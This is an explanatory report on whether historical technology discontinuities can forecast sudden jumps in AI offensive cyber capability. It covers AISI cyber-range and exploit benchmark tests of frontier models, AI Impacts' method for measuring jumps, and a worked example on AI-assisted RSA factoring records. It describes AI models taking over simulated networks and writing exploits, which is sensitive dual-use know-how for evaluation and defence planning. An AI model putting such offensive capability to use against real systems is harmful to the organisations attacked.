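# Forecasting sudden jumps in offensive cyber capability from historical technology discontinuities

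## What is being forecast, and how offensive cyber capability is tested

On 1 December 2026 the UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises British organisations on computer security, published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems and use them to gain access or control. The announcement followed a test in which two OpenAI models took over a simulated company network that an older model had failed to break into. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI models, ran the test and reported it the same day in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

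The agency was fairly guarded about the current level of danger. It thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British company networks, chiefly those that fall short of basic security standards. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that the agency also warned against treating the test as proof that AI can reliably defeat any well-defended organisation. The agency was more urgent in advising that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is now probably out of date. It based that advice on the speed of recent progress rather than the current level of capability.

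New models represent a "step change" only if they perform well above the trend set by earlier models. A first success on a hard test doesn't show this, because models that improve by the same small amount every month will also pass a given test for the first time at some point. Showing a step requires a measure on which both old and new models have scores, enough old scores to fit a trend, and a new score too far above that trend to be explained by chance. The network in AISI's test was new, and AISI had results on it for only three models. That is too few to fit a trend, so the case for a step has to draw on other tests as well.

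The wider question is whether forecasters can use sudden jumps in past technologies to estimate how likely an abrupt jump is on a specific hacking task, such as writing a working exploit or taking over a simulated network. According to Hsu's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* (2015), AI Impacts, a project founded by researchers from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the University of California, Berkeley, began collecting historical jumps in 2015 to assess whether AI might also advance suddenly, and offered $50 to $500 for a strong example. AI Impacts calls such a jump a discontinuity and measures it by how many years of progress at the earlier rate arrived at once.

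Two ideas from statistics connect a collection like that to a forecast. A base rate is how often an event occurred in a set of comparable past cases. If a commuter's train ran late on 6 of the last 40 mornings, the base rate of lateness is 15%, which is a sensible first guess about tomorrow before she checks the weather. A reference class is the set of past cases the forecaster treats as comparable. A couple estimating how long their new kitchen will take could look at every kitchen in town, kitchens in houses as old as theirs, or their builder's last five jobs, and they would probably get three different answers.

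Forecasting hacking capability involves the same choice of reference class. The class could be every technology with a long enough record, only software, or only earlier AI models on the same sort of test. The broad class has plenty of cases, but most are only loosely similar to an AI model writing exploits. Narrowing it leaves closer matches but very few of them. The 2015 bounties rewarded people for finding jumps, but estimating a base rate also requires counting the technologies that never jumped.

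### Vulnerabilities, exploits and zero-days

A vulnerability is a weakness in software, or in its setup, that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend. An exploit is a working way to take advantage of a vulnerability. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers can use before the software's maker knows of it. The name refers to the zero days the maker has had to repair it, so even a diligent organisation has no patch to install.

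Finding a vulnerability and building an exploit for it are different skills. The research group Epoch AI illustrates the difference with an example in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Discovery might mean reading a program's code to find lines that would let someone corrupt the computer's memory. Exploit development then means working out how to corrupt the memory precisely enough to crash the program or make it run the attacker's code. An attack on a new flaw requires both skills. Both are also useful to defenders, because a working exploit is good evidence that a suspected flaw is real, which saves the software's maintainers from investigating false alarms.

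The distinction between finding flaws and developing exploits matters for forecasting because the two skills may not advance together and spending affects them differently. Many searchers can look for flaws in parallel, so a surge in the number found may reflect more searching rather than greater skill. In June 2026, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. It was confident that exploit development had advanced greatly but unsure how large the practical advance in discovery had been. It also found no benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring rule) that measured the discovery of flaws in source code and on which leading models still had room to improve. Most of the numerical record is therefore about exploits, so forecasts based on it are mainly about exploits too.

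### Three kinds of test

The capture-the-flag puzzle, which AI testers borrowed from competitions among human hackers, is the oldest test in common use. The model must find and exploit a weakness in a small target system to retrieve a hidden string of text, the "flag", which proves that it got in. AISI sorts its puzzles into four grades, from "technical non-expert" to "expert". In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, it cautioned that even the expert puzzles test specific skills in isolation.

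Exploit benchmarks use flaws that people have already found in real software. The CyberGym benchmark gives the model descriptions of 1,507 historical vulnerabilities. For each one, the model has to make the faulty program crash in a way that the repaired version does not. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, all in the engine that runs web-page code in Google's Chrome browser. It awards up to 16 points per flaw, with full marks for making the engine run code of the attacker's choosing.

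A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must carry out a multi-step attack across several machines. The model receives an objective and must work out and complete every step by itself. AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

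The labels on these tests can mislead. "Exploit" can mean either crashing a program or taking full control of it, though full control is much harder. OpenAI runs another benchmark, CVE-Bench, in what it calls a "0-day" setting, where the model gets neither the source code nor a description of the flaw. But the flaws are already publicly documented, so success does not mean the model has discovered a zero-day in the ordinary sense.

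Scores also depend on the token budget, which is the amount of text a model may read and write while attempting a task. Tokens are words or pieces of words. A model that fails a task with a small budget may pass with a larger one. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens on its easier puzzles, 50 million on the harder ones and up to 100 million on The Last Ones, where Mythos Preview was still making progress as it neared the limit.

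These limits can determine a test's result. In the test behind the NCSC announcement, the median successful run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Zorz reported in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 50 million tokens would have cut off at least half of those runs. A tester who raised the limit between one model and the next could therefore make capability appear to jump even if the models were equally capable.

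A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models. In June 2026, Epoch AI counted ExploitBench among the new benchmarks that still had room for higher scores. Before the end of the year, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on it.

The highest possible score can also be well below 100%. ExploitGym tests whether a model can use each of 898 real flaws to make the target run the attacker's code, but it estimates that only 60 to 70% of the flaws permit this. A perfect model would therefore score about 65%, which would look mediocre to anyone unaware of the limit.

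Saturation can hide a jump, as it did at first with Mythos Preview. On benchmarks near their ceilings, the model looked about level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the gap showed only on newer and harder tests. The usual remedy is to build a new test, but a new test has no past scores and so no trend against which to judge the next model. It may also soon become too easy. AISI spent five months building the range behind the NCSC announcement, and models solved it the first time AISI used it.

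### Why suddenness matters

Suppose AI models reach a given level of hacking skill on the same date in two worlds. In one, the trend had pointed to that date for two years, and in the other, nobody expected it for another three. The models are equally dangerous in both, but in the second world the people who have to respond have lost the time they would have used to prepare, and several of the main defences take months or years to put in place.

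Patching is the clearest example. Once a software maker releases a patch, every organisation that uses the software has to test it, install it and check that nothing else has broken. The NCSC now wants organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and to replace or disconnect old systems that they cannot patch, KBY Technologies reported. In *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'*, the NCSC had already told them to get ready for a surge of patches. The surge was visible by November, when major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, had received more than a thousand fixes in a month, according to Martin (2026) in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*.

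Organisations cannot simply install patches faster. *CTO at NCSC Summary* (Whitehouse, 2026) quotes a letter from the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, warning that quicker patching could itself cause failures if firms do not adapt their testing and recovery procedures. Organisations budget a year ahead for work such as changing those procedures or replacing an old system. AI may eventually do much of this work, but an NCSC official argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, as Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026).

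Access rules, which set who may use a model and for what, can give defenders time to prepare. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations so that they could repair their software before others had a comparable tool. This head start lasts only until someone releases a similar model without restrictions. AISI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the leading models by four to six months, and the NCSC therefore expects open models to reach comparable hacking skill during 2027. If the lag stays the same regardless of how much the leading models improve, a bigger jump in their capability leaves defenders with more to do in the same few months.

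A sudden advance on a test need not bring a sudden wave of attacks. In late September, officials had seen no rise in attacks to match the record number of patches. Two months later, the NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The agency added that none of the weaknesses involved was new. It attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to widely available hacking software, cheap open models and illegally resold access to other models. This looks more like existing capability spreading than a new jump, so a forecast of jumps covers only part of the danger. It also suggests that defenders have some time between a laboratory result and its consequences outside, though a few months is short compared with the time it takes to replace old equipment.

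Safety thresholds also depend on warning, because some AI developers promise to apply stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of capability. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level for hacking if, without human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a general goal. The company had rated its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, one level lower, at "High". Before releasing the next model, Astra, it wrote that it could not rule out "Critical".

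A threshold of this kind works well when models approach it gradually, because the developer can see it coming and build the safeguards first. When capability jumps, a model may pass the threshold between one round of tests and the next. The developer then has to finish the safeguards before the planned release or delay it. Outside testers are no better placed to see a jump coming. *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (Geo News, 2026) reports that the speed of progress caught AISI off guard.

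## What counts as a discontinuity and how its size is calculated

Measuring discontinuities in years of progress lets researchers compare ships, explosives and chess programs, which share no physical unit. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) defines a moderate discontinuity as 10 to 100 years of progress at past rates arriving at once, and a large one as at least 100 years. A development that arrives six years early may matter a good deal, but it falls below the 10-year threshold.

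### From a candidate to a number

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes the procedure as it stood in December 2019. The procedure starts with a search for candidates. The researchers gathered about ninety suggestions from social media, friends, the 2015 bounties and image searches for abrupt-looking graphs, so the collection leans heavily towards jumps. They have yet to fully investigate about fifty of the suggestions.

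The next step is to choose a metric for the technology, and this choice can determine whether a jump appears at all. Possible metrics for a cotton gin, which removes the seeds from cotton, include the pounds of cotton a worker cleans in a day, the cost of cleaning a dollar's worth of cotton, and the number of workers it injures. The researchers preferred metrics with good records and left out those sure to jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

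They then collected the best value known at each date and erred on the low side. If a machine in 1909 achieved between 10 and 12 units, they wrote down 10. If progress happened sometime between 2010 and 2015, they dated it to 2015. This is sensible, but understating one record makes the next look like a bigger jump. They didn't test a point for a discontinuity if it had fewer than two predecessors or if they suspected earlier records were missing.

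Estimating the past rate takes the most judgment. A researcher has to decide whether the earlier values grew by a steady amount each year (a linear trend) or by a steady percentage (an exponential one), and when the current trend began. If a metric was flat from 1900 to 1967 and steep afterwards, the researcher might compare a 1992 record with the trend since 1967. AI Impacts leaned towards exponential curves in doubtful cases and didn't look for more complicated curves that might fit better. One unusually fast record did not change the expected rate, but after two in a row the researchers started a new, faster trend.

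The rate itself is the average between the first and last points of the chosen period. Everything between those two points drops out of the calculation, so a badly chosen starting point can distort the result. Each new point then gets a size from this formula:

years early = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

In AI Impacts' example, a metric stood at 600 units five years ago and had been growing by 2 units a year. A new development has now raised it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took 5, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

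Because of the subtraction at the end, AI Impacts does not count a sudden jump that only makes up for a period without progress. For example, if the metric had stayed at 600 for a century and then jumped to 800, the formula would give 100 − 100 = 0.

For an exponential trend, logarithms replace the plain differences:

years early = ln(new value ÷ last value) ÷ past growth rate − years elapsed

For an exponential trend, the past growth rate is ln(last value ÷ first value) divided by the years between those two points. Suppose the metric in the example had taken 50 years to climb from 500 to 600. A linear trend gives growth of 2 units a year and a discontinuity of 95 years, as before. An exponential trend gives growth of about 0.36% a year, so the rise from 600 to 800 is worth 79 years of progress and the discontinuity is 74 years. The data are the same in both cases, so the 21-year difference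 comes entirely from the researcher's choice of trend shape.

When a technology's capability doubles at a steady pace, it is easier to measure a jump by counting doublings. If capability doubles every two years and a new system is eight times as good as one released a year earlier, the improvement is three doublings, or six years of progress in one year, so the system is five years early.

By the same arithmetic, a ten-year discontinuity is very hard to achieve in a fast-moving field. If capability doubles every six months, ten years of progress is twenty doublings, or about a millionfold improvement. A test scored from 0 to 100% usually can't measure a jump that large.

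The last step is to judge whether the discontinuity is robust, meaning that it clearly departs from a well-formed past trend. If the earlier data points were few or scattered, a new point some way off the trend line is not very surprising. Two cotton gins, from 1747 and 1788, each appeared more than a thousand years ahead of the past trend, but the records of early gins are so patchy that the jumps may only reflect missing data. A single researcher made this judgment for each case, and another might sometimes have decided differently.

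### Accelerations, thresholds, surprises and social effects

People use words like "leap" and "breakthrough" for several things the formula does not measure. The one most easily confused with a discontinuity is an acceleration, a lasting rise in the rate of progress. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper on AI progress, writes capability at time t as C(t), the rate of improvement as the first derivative C′(t), and acceleration as the second derivative C″(t). In this notation, a discontinuity is a jump in C, while in an acceleration C′ rises and stays higher.

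A metric that grows by a steady 10% a year gains more units every year, so C′ rises even when nothing unusual has happened. The acceleration that matters for forecasting is a lasting change in slope when the metric is plotted on a scale where the old trend is a straight line (a logarithmic scale, for exponential growth).

Suppose a metric grows by 10 units a year. If it jumps by 200 units and then returns to its old pace, it stays twenty years ahead of the old trend. If its pace instead doubles to 20 units a year, it takes twenty years to build the same lead, and each annual record comes only one year sooner after the previous record than it would have at the old rate. A researcher applying the formula record by record would find no discontinuity in the second case.

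The first jet-propelled car appeared just before the pace of improvement in the land speed record rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour per year. AI Impacts found no discontinuity equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate when it used a single linear trend for all the records. It found four, the largest equal to 25 years, when it used separate linear trends for shorter periods.

A forecaster cannot tell from one surprising result whether it is a one-off jump or the start of an acceleration. After a one-off jump, the next model should improve at the old pace from a higher starting point, whereas in an acceleration it will again improve much faster than that. Forecasters therefore have good reason to wait for later results before drawing conclusions from an announcement.

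Crossing a threshold, such as when a model first passes a hard test, is also different from a discontinuity. Steady progress is enough to cause a crossing, and anyone following the trend can predict it.

How surprising an advance is depends on which trends the observer was following. AI Impacts found no discontinuity of more than ten years in the ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, although programs went from losing to the best human players to beating them easily. Someone who followed only the famous matches could have found this abrupt. A large discontinuity can also be partly predictable. The first intercontinental missile, in 1957, was about 500 years ahead of the trend in how fast a weapon could be sent across the Atlantic. But rockets had been getting faster and flying further for years, and anyone tracking them could have seen roughly what would happen once they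 had the range to cross it.

A discontinuity's size in years is a poor guide to its social effect. The SS Great Eastern, a British passenger ship of 1858, seems to have weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and AI Impacts puts it around 400 years ahead of trend. But its owners never filled its holds, and it lost money for years until they sold it.

### AlexNet, penicillin and the Royal Navy

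AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest for labelling photographs, was a few years ahead of the trend. AI Impacts measured the share of images labelled wrongly, the logarithm of that share and its inverse, and found no discontinuity of more than ten years in any of them. AlexNet did much to start the current era of AI, and it is the sort of event most people in the field would call a sudden jump.

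The trend covered only two years, though, so this is weaker evidence of smooth progress than it might sound. An error rate also can't fall below zero. If 30% of labels are wrong and the figure falls by 3 points a year, a straight line reaches zero in ten years. Even a perfect program arriving a year later would be only nine years early, so no result could meet the ten-year threshold. Checking the logarithm and the inverse of the error rate was worthwhile because they have no such limit. Still, "no discontinuity" here means that AlexNet was less than ten years early, and it could have been an important step even if it was well short of that.

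AI Impacts examined penicillin's effect on syphilis, a disease the drug was widely used to treat. It found no discontinuity of more than ten years in American syphilis deaths between 1916 and 2015 or in the number of cases between 1941 and 2008, although both fell steeply. The fastest fall in deaths began slightly before penicillin could have been in broad use.

Part of the explanation is that doctors already had an effective treatment for syphilis. Penicillin was not much more effective than its predecessor for patients who completed treatment, but it was far less unpleasant, so more patients probably completed it. The researchers also looked briefly at the effectiveness of treatment and its overall burden, including both cost and what patients had to endure. They saw no large jump in either, but were not confident about this. The finding covers only syphilis and may not hold for antibiotics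 in general, because they did not check every infection penicillin treats.

Royal Navy ships present the opposite problem because the formula finds many jumps, and it is unclear whether they mean anything. Between 1637 and 1876, the tonnage of the navy's largest class of warship had eleven discontinuities of 10 to 100 years, and displacement (the weight of water the ship pushes aside) had six. Those counts assume a linear or exponential trend. AI Impacts also found a hyperbolic curve, and relative to that curve neither measure had a discontinuity of more than ten years.

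A hyperbolic trend rises faster than any exponential. In its simplest form, the value at time t is a constant divided by (T − t), where T is a fixed future date, so the value grows without limit as t approaches T. The formula for years early still works if one replaces each value with its negative inverse, −1 ÷ value, which rises in a straight line. A jump that would take decades at a constant percentage growth rate may take only a few years on a hyperbolic trend.

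For the warships, the hyperbola reaches infinite size at T, in the late 1860s. Measured against this curve, the Great Eastern's lead shrinks from about 400 years to 11 or 13. The lead could hardly have been larger, because the ship was launched in 1858, only about that many years before T.

The hyperbola doesn't show that ship size really grew smoothly, because someone who fits a curve after seeing all the data can usually make the jumps smaller, and this curve eventually implies impossibly large ships. After the Great Eastern, builders seem to have taken about forty years to produce a larger ship. But a shipbuilder in 1850 who drew only straight lines and exponentials would have missed a visible pattern and been surprised repeatedly. In an independent study, *Discontinuous Progress*, Sempere met the same difficulty and concluded that whether a point is a discontinuity depends on the model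 used to extrapolate. One of his cases was the record time for circling the world, in which planes overtook ships and Yuri Gagarin's spacecraft overtook planes. Nobody could have projected that sequence from the gains in ship speed early in the nineteenth century.

The fair test for forecasting is to compare a jump with the curve that a careful person would have drawn before it happened. A curve chosen afterwards may help explain the jump but can't show that anyone should have expected it.

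### A worked example from code-breaking

Factoring RSA numbers is one of the few tasks close to hacking with a public record long enough to run the formula on. RSA is a widely used method of encryption. Its public key contains a very large number, the product of two secret primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the messages. In 1991 RSA Laboratories published a list of such numbers and offered prizes for factoring some of them. The contest ended in 2007, but people have kept working through the list. Progress on the list is an unusually clean metric because anyone can check an answer by multiplying two numbers.

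The size of a factoring record is usually measured by the length of the factored number in bits, or binary digits. The record stood at 829 bits from February 2020 until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI company Cognition, factored the 862-bit RSA-260 using the company's coding agent, Devin. Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with the company's model, Claude. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) lists the two primes. Weis ran the work on idle graphics processors, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). Two records in 16 days, after more than six years without one, look like a jump.

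These are the main steps in the record. The dates from 2003 to 2020 match *Integer Factoring Records*, a list of the largest numbers that anyone has factored.

| Number | Length in bits | Date factored |
|---|---|---|
| RSA-100 | 330 | 1 April 1991 |
| RSA-155 | 512 | 22 August 1999 |
| RSA-576 | 576 | 3 December 2003 |
| RSA-200 | 663 | 9 May 2005 |
| RSA-768 | 768 | 12 December 2009 |
| RSA-240 | 795 | 2 December 2019 |
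| RSA-250 | 829 | 28 February 2020 |
| RSA-260 | 862 | 3 September 2026 |
| RSA-896 | 896 | 19 September 2026 |

Over a long baseline, from RSA-100 to RSA-250, the factoring record rose by 499 bits in 28.9 years, or 17.3 bits a year. RSA-260 added 33 bits, or 1.9 years of progress at that rate, but came 6.5 years after RSA-250, so it was 4.6 years late. Including RSA-260 lowers the rate to 15.0 bits a year. RSA-896 added another 34 bits, or 2.3 years of progress at the new rate, and came 16 days after RSA-260, so it was 2.2 years early.

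A recent baseline, starting from RSA-768 in December 2009, makes a jump look larger because progress had slowed. The record rose by only 61 bits over the next 10.2 years, or 6.0 bits a year. The results for both baselines are below, along with the figures for treating the two September records as one event.

| Baseline | RSA-260 | RSA-896 | Both as one event |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April 1991 | 4.6 years late | 2.2 years early | 2.7 years late |
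| From December 2009 | 1.0 year late | 6.0 years early | 4.7 years early |

Neither baseline gives ten years, so the September records are not a discontinuity in bits by AI Impacts' definition. Even starting the trend at RSA-250, which is about the most generous choice available, makes RSA-896 less than seven years early. The records seemed dramatic largely because of the long gap before them, which the formula subtracts.

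However, the calculation deducts the gap only once. It deducted all six and a half years from RSA-260's advance and then measured RSA-896 from RSA-260, so RSA-896 alone shows a larger discontinuity than the two records together. When several records arrive close together, it is probably wise to calculate their discontinuities both separately and together.

RSA-250, factored in February 2020, is the only point since 2009 that passes ten years, and it came before AI agents played any part in factoring records. The record rose by 27 bits in the ten years between RSA-768 and RSA-240. The team that factored RSA-240 then added 34 bits in 88 days, which makes RSA-250 about 12 years early on a baseline from 2009 but only two years early on the long baseline. The 12-year figure is hardly robust, since its trend consists of two points, but it shows how easily a slow decade followed by a rapid gain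 can produce a moderate discontinuity.

An RSA number's length in bits is also a poor guide to how hard it is to factor. Each extra bit in an ordinary shared secret key doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try, but an extra bit in an RSA number adds much less difficulty. Cook, in *New RSA number factored*, calculated that an 862-bit RSA key is about as strong as a 74-bit shared key. Hall, in *What’s the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?*, quotes Emmanuel Thomé, who helped factor RSA-250, as expecting RSA-260 to take roughly three times as much computation. RSA-260 is only 4% longer in bits.

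If the metric were difficulty, the September records would probably still not pass ten years. A rough check, which assumes that Thomé's threefold increase holds for every ten decimal digits across this range, again puts RSA-896 about six years early on an exponential baseline from 2009. The result barely changes because the logarithm of the work rises almost linearly with the number of bits. A straight line through the same estimates would put RSA-260 seventeen years early, a moderate discontinuity. But a straight line is a poor fit for something that triples at regular steps, and a researcher following AI Impacts' rules would have chosen the exponential.

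Neither version accounts for the computing and labor the work required. According to Schneier (2020), in *RSA-250 Factored*, factoring RSA-250 took about 2,700 core-years (years of work by a single processor core), spread over tens of thousands of machines. Lu used about 4,900 days of graphics-processor time and software built on the same open-source program. The two figures are hard to compare directly. The agents seem to have helped mainly with engineering, by adapting a known method to faster hardware, and one person could now lead work that had needed a team of specialists.

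The cost of an attack can also fall without a new record. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that agents working with cryptographers found cheaper ways to factor 1024-bit keys and to forge signatures made with them. Nobody has publicly factored a 1024-bit number from the list, so the record in bits did not change. For an organisation still using such keys, the cost of breaking them matters more than the record.

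### Smooth curves that still catch people unprepared

Some critics think this approach measures the wrong thing. They argue that with enough archival data and hindsight, a researcher can find a smooth curve behind almost any upheaval. Coronavirus infections rose along a fairly regular curve in early 2020, yet they overwhelmed governments within weeks. European ships grew larger over centuries, but the Aztecs encountered the result all at once. To these critics, it seems perverse to tell everyone else that nothing sudden happened because a few specialists had watched a number climb without understanding what it would lead to.

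The critics are right that smooth progress can overwhelm people. Radar improved gradually through many versions during the Second World War, and German submarines still became much less effective once the Allies deployed it. But how sudden a change is for the people facing it depends on when they notice it and how fast they can respond, as well as on the technology. Two navies facing the same radar could have had quite different amounts of warning. Suddenness in this sense therefore needs to be measured separately from distance above a trend.

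One way to measure defenders' exposure is to compare the warning time with the response time. Suppose AI models improve steadily from harmless to dangerous against a certain kind of hospital system over eight months, and the hospital needs fourteen months to replace that system. Even if it starts on the first day, it will be exposed for six months, despite the lack of a discontinuity. If the models had instead jumped ten years ahead of trend on a task that no attacker could use for another two years, the hospital would have had time to replace the system.

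Past discontinuities can help with only part of that estimate. They give some idea of how often a technology departs from its trend in a way that could reduce the eight months to zero. How long the hospital takes to replace its equipment depends on budgets, suppliers and staff, so that part of the estimate would have to come from hospitals.

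## How often past technologies jumped, and what caused the jumps

AI Impacts applied its formula to 38 trends, such as the height of buildings and the speed of messages across the Atlantic, in 21 areas of technology. It found discontinuities of ten years or more in 20 of the trends. There were 88 in total, and 39 were large (at least a century). But many of the 88 departed from sparse or erratic trends, and the researchers judged only 20 to be robust, 14 of them large.

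Ten events account for those 14 jumps. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic counts twice, for example, because it broke the trends in how fast passengers could cross and how fast an army could have sent a bomb across. Grace (2020), one of the study's main authors, thinks in *Discontinuous progress in history* that the number of events means more than the number of jumps, since anyone can define any number of near-identical trends. Five more events caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years, and another 48 caused only doubtful ones. Grace would not be surprised if further checking changed one or two of the ten, but would be surprised if the list gained or lost more than three.

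### What each frequency measures

The frequencies in the study range from 0.1% to 53%, mostly because they have different denominators. Each of the last three rows below is an average of per-trend figures.

| Frequency | What AI Impacts counted | What it divided by |
|---|---|---|
| 53% | The 20 trends with any discontinuity of ten years or more | 38 trends |
| 39% | The 15 trends with a large discontinuity | 38 trends |
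| 32% | The 12 trends with a large, robust discontinuity | 38 trends |
| 0.001 a year | Large, robust discontinuities in a trend | Years the trend covers |
| 1.4% | Data points that were large, robust discontinuities | All new data points in the trend |
| 14% | Progress that came from large, robust discontinuities | All progress in the trend |

The 32% is the share of trends that had a large, robust jump at some point in the period the researchers examined. That period ranges from two years, for the labelling of photographs, to several thousand, for the height of structures, so the 32% isn't the chance of a jump in a given year or decade. The yearly rate is 0.001, or one large, robust jump per thousand years of an average trend. At that rate, a trend has about a 1% chance of at least one jump in ten years and a 26% chance in 300 years, which is compatible with the 32%.

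The yearly rate of jumps depends heavily on the averaging method. Suppose one trend covers 100 years, another covers 5,000, and each contains one jump. The average of their two yearly rates is about 0.5%, but two jumps in a combined 5,100 years is about 0.04% a year. AI Impacts averaged the trends' rates to get its 0.1% a year. Pooling all the years of every metric gives about 0.02%, though a few trends that begin with thousands of years of poor data heavily influence that number.

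Large, robust discontinuities made up about 1.4% of data points but 14% of all progress, because each added much more progress than the average data point. In the trends that had at least one, they made up 4.9% of data points and 38% of progress. The share of data points is relevant to whether the next result will be a jump, and the share of progress to how much of the total improvement will arrive suddenly.

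These figures also give extra weight to areas of technology that are measured by several similar trends. Three of the 12 trends with a large, robust jump measure the height of structures in slightly different ways, and the same pyramid caused the jump in all three. If we count areas of technology instead of trends, nine out of 21 (43%) had a large, robust jump.

### Why the figures are a loose upper bound

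AI Impacts searched for technologies that had jumped instead of sampling technologies at random, because it wanted to learn how easy large discontinuities are to find and where they tend to arise. Measuring their frequency in a well-defined class of technologies would have been hard, partly because good data is so rare. Since the search favoured technologies with jumps, AI Impacts treats its frequencies as something like an upper bound for technology in general.

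A smaller effect works in the opposite direction, because the researchers examined some trends for only part of their history and will have missed any jumps outside that period. Of the 12 trends with a large, robust discontinuity, two (17%) had a second one. Among the trends they had searched thoroughly enough to find a second, the share was 20%. The small difference hints that the missed jumps matter little, although it concerns only repeat jumps and comes from very few cases.

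Grace ended the project thinking that jumps were more common than she had first believed, though still not very common. Early on, many of the suggested examples turned out to be smooth, which she took as a sign that real jumps were rare. The team later found many discontinuities in places where they weren't particularly looking for them. People are probably not very good at guessing which technologies jumped, in which case selecting suggested examples inflated the figures less than one might fear. However, some of the extra jumps are ones that a person looking at the graph would ignore and that only a systematic calculation would flag.

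### Sempere's survey of fifty technologies

A better way to estimate a base rate is to pick the technologies first and then look for jumps. Sempere did this in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020), taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list that includes aviation and nuclear weapons as well as candles and roller coasters. The list's editors presumably did not choose technologies because they had progressed suddenly, although they may have favoured famous technologies and those of the English-speaking world.

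Sempere judged that 19 of the 50 technologies had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably didn't. He called 12 of the discontinuities "big", which is 24% of the list. He then supposed that closer investigation would confirm about a third of the 12 as large and robust in AI Impacts' sense, leaving four out of 50, or 8%. The range of 8% to 24% therefore comes from using two definitions of a jump and is not a statistical margin of error.

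Sempere made these judgments mostly from Wikipedia articles and without a formula. He could therefore include technologies that AI Impacts had to leave out for lack of usable numbers, but the result depends heavily on one person's impressions. He suspected that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. His notes on each technology, in *Added techprior database* (2020), show that he counted the transistor among the 12 big jumps despite marking it only as a "maybe", and that he barely knew the field for several other technologies.

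The entry closest to hacking is cryptography, where he saw a medium-sized jump, plausibly with the invention of the one-time pad (a cipher that nobody can break if its users follow the rules). He added that ranking cryptography against the code-breaking of its own age seems more natural than ranking it on an absolute scale. Attacks on computers are also hard to rank on an absolute scale, since the defences improve too.

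One commenter on the survey described the two samples as stages of a funnel. AI Impacts started from technologies that someone had suggested, dropped the unpromising ones after a quick look, and gathered data on the rest. Its 32% is the share of those promising cases that proved large and robust. Sempere estimated roughly what share of technologies in general would look promising. Multiplying his share by the share of promising cases that survive closer study would give a frequency for technology as a whole.

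Eight technologies appear in both studies, which allows a rough check. Sempere had marked seven of them as plausibly big jumps and the eighth as a possible medium one. AI Impacts found discontinuities in three, all large and robust. That share is close to the one-third Sempere had supposed, and multiplying it by his 24% gives 9%. But eight cases are too few to estimate the share precisely. If the true share were 32%, two confirmed jumps would have been about as likely as three.

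Sempere also estimated how long technologies take to jump. Among those with a big discontinuity, it came an average of 1,055 years after the technology was first mentioned, a rate of about 0.1% a year, but a few technologies with ancient roots greatly raise that average. He then excluded printing and counted from 1750, or from the technology's beginning if that was later. The average fell to 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. The 11 times in that average range from 13 to 163 years, so a constant 1% is a simplification.

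That rate applies only to technologies that have a big jump at some point, and nobody knows in advance which those are. Sempere arrived at a rate of about 0.1% a year after allowing for the roughly 90% of technologies that never have a large, robust jump. This matches AI Impacts' rate, but partly by luck, because AI Impacts, unlike Sempere, chose its trends for their jumps.

The two studies disagree most visibly about printing, where the data are poor enough that both readings are reasonable. Sempere counts it as a big jump, and he objects that AI Impacts' requirement of a clear earlier trend excludes jumps that probably happened but were poorly recorded. AI Impacts had figures for book production only every fifty or a hundred years. Production rose sharply after the printing press, but it rose nearly as much in neighbouring centuries, so AI Impacts couldn't call the increase a clear departure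 from the earlier trend.

### What caused the ten large, robust jumps

| Event | Date | Trend | Years of progress at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, Egypt | about 2650 BC | Height of structures | more than 1,000 |
| SS Great Eastern | 1858 | Size of ships | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable | 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable | 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
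| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude of man-made objects | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of a military payload | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | more than 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Power for a given weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload | about 500 |
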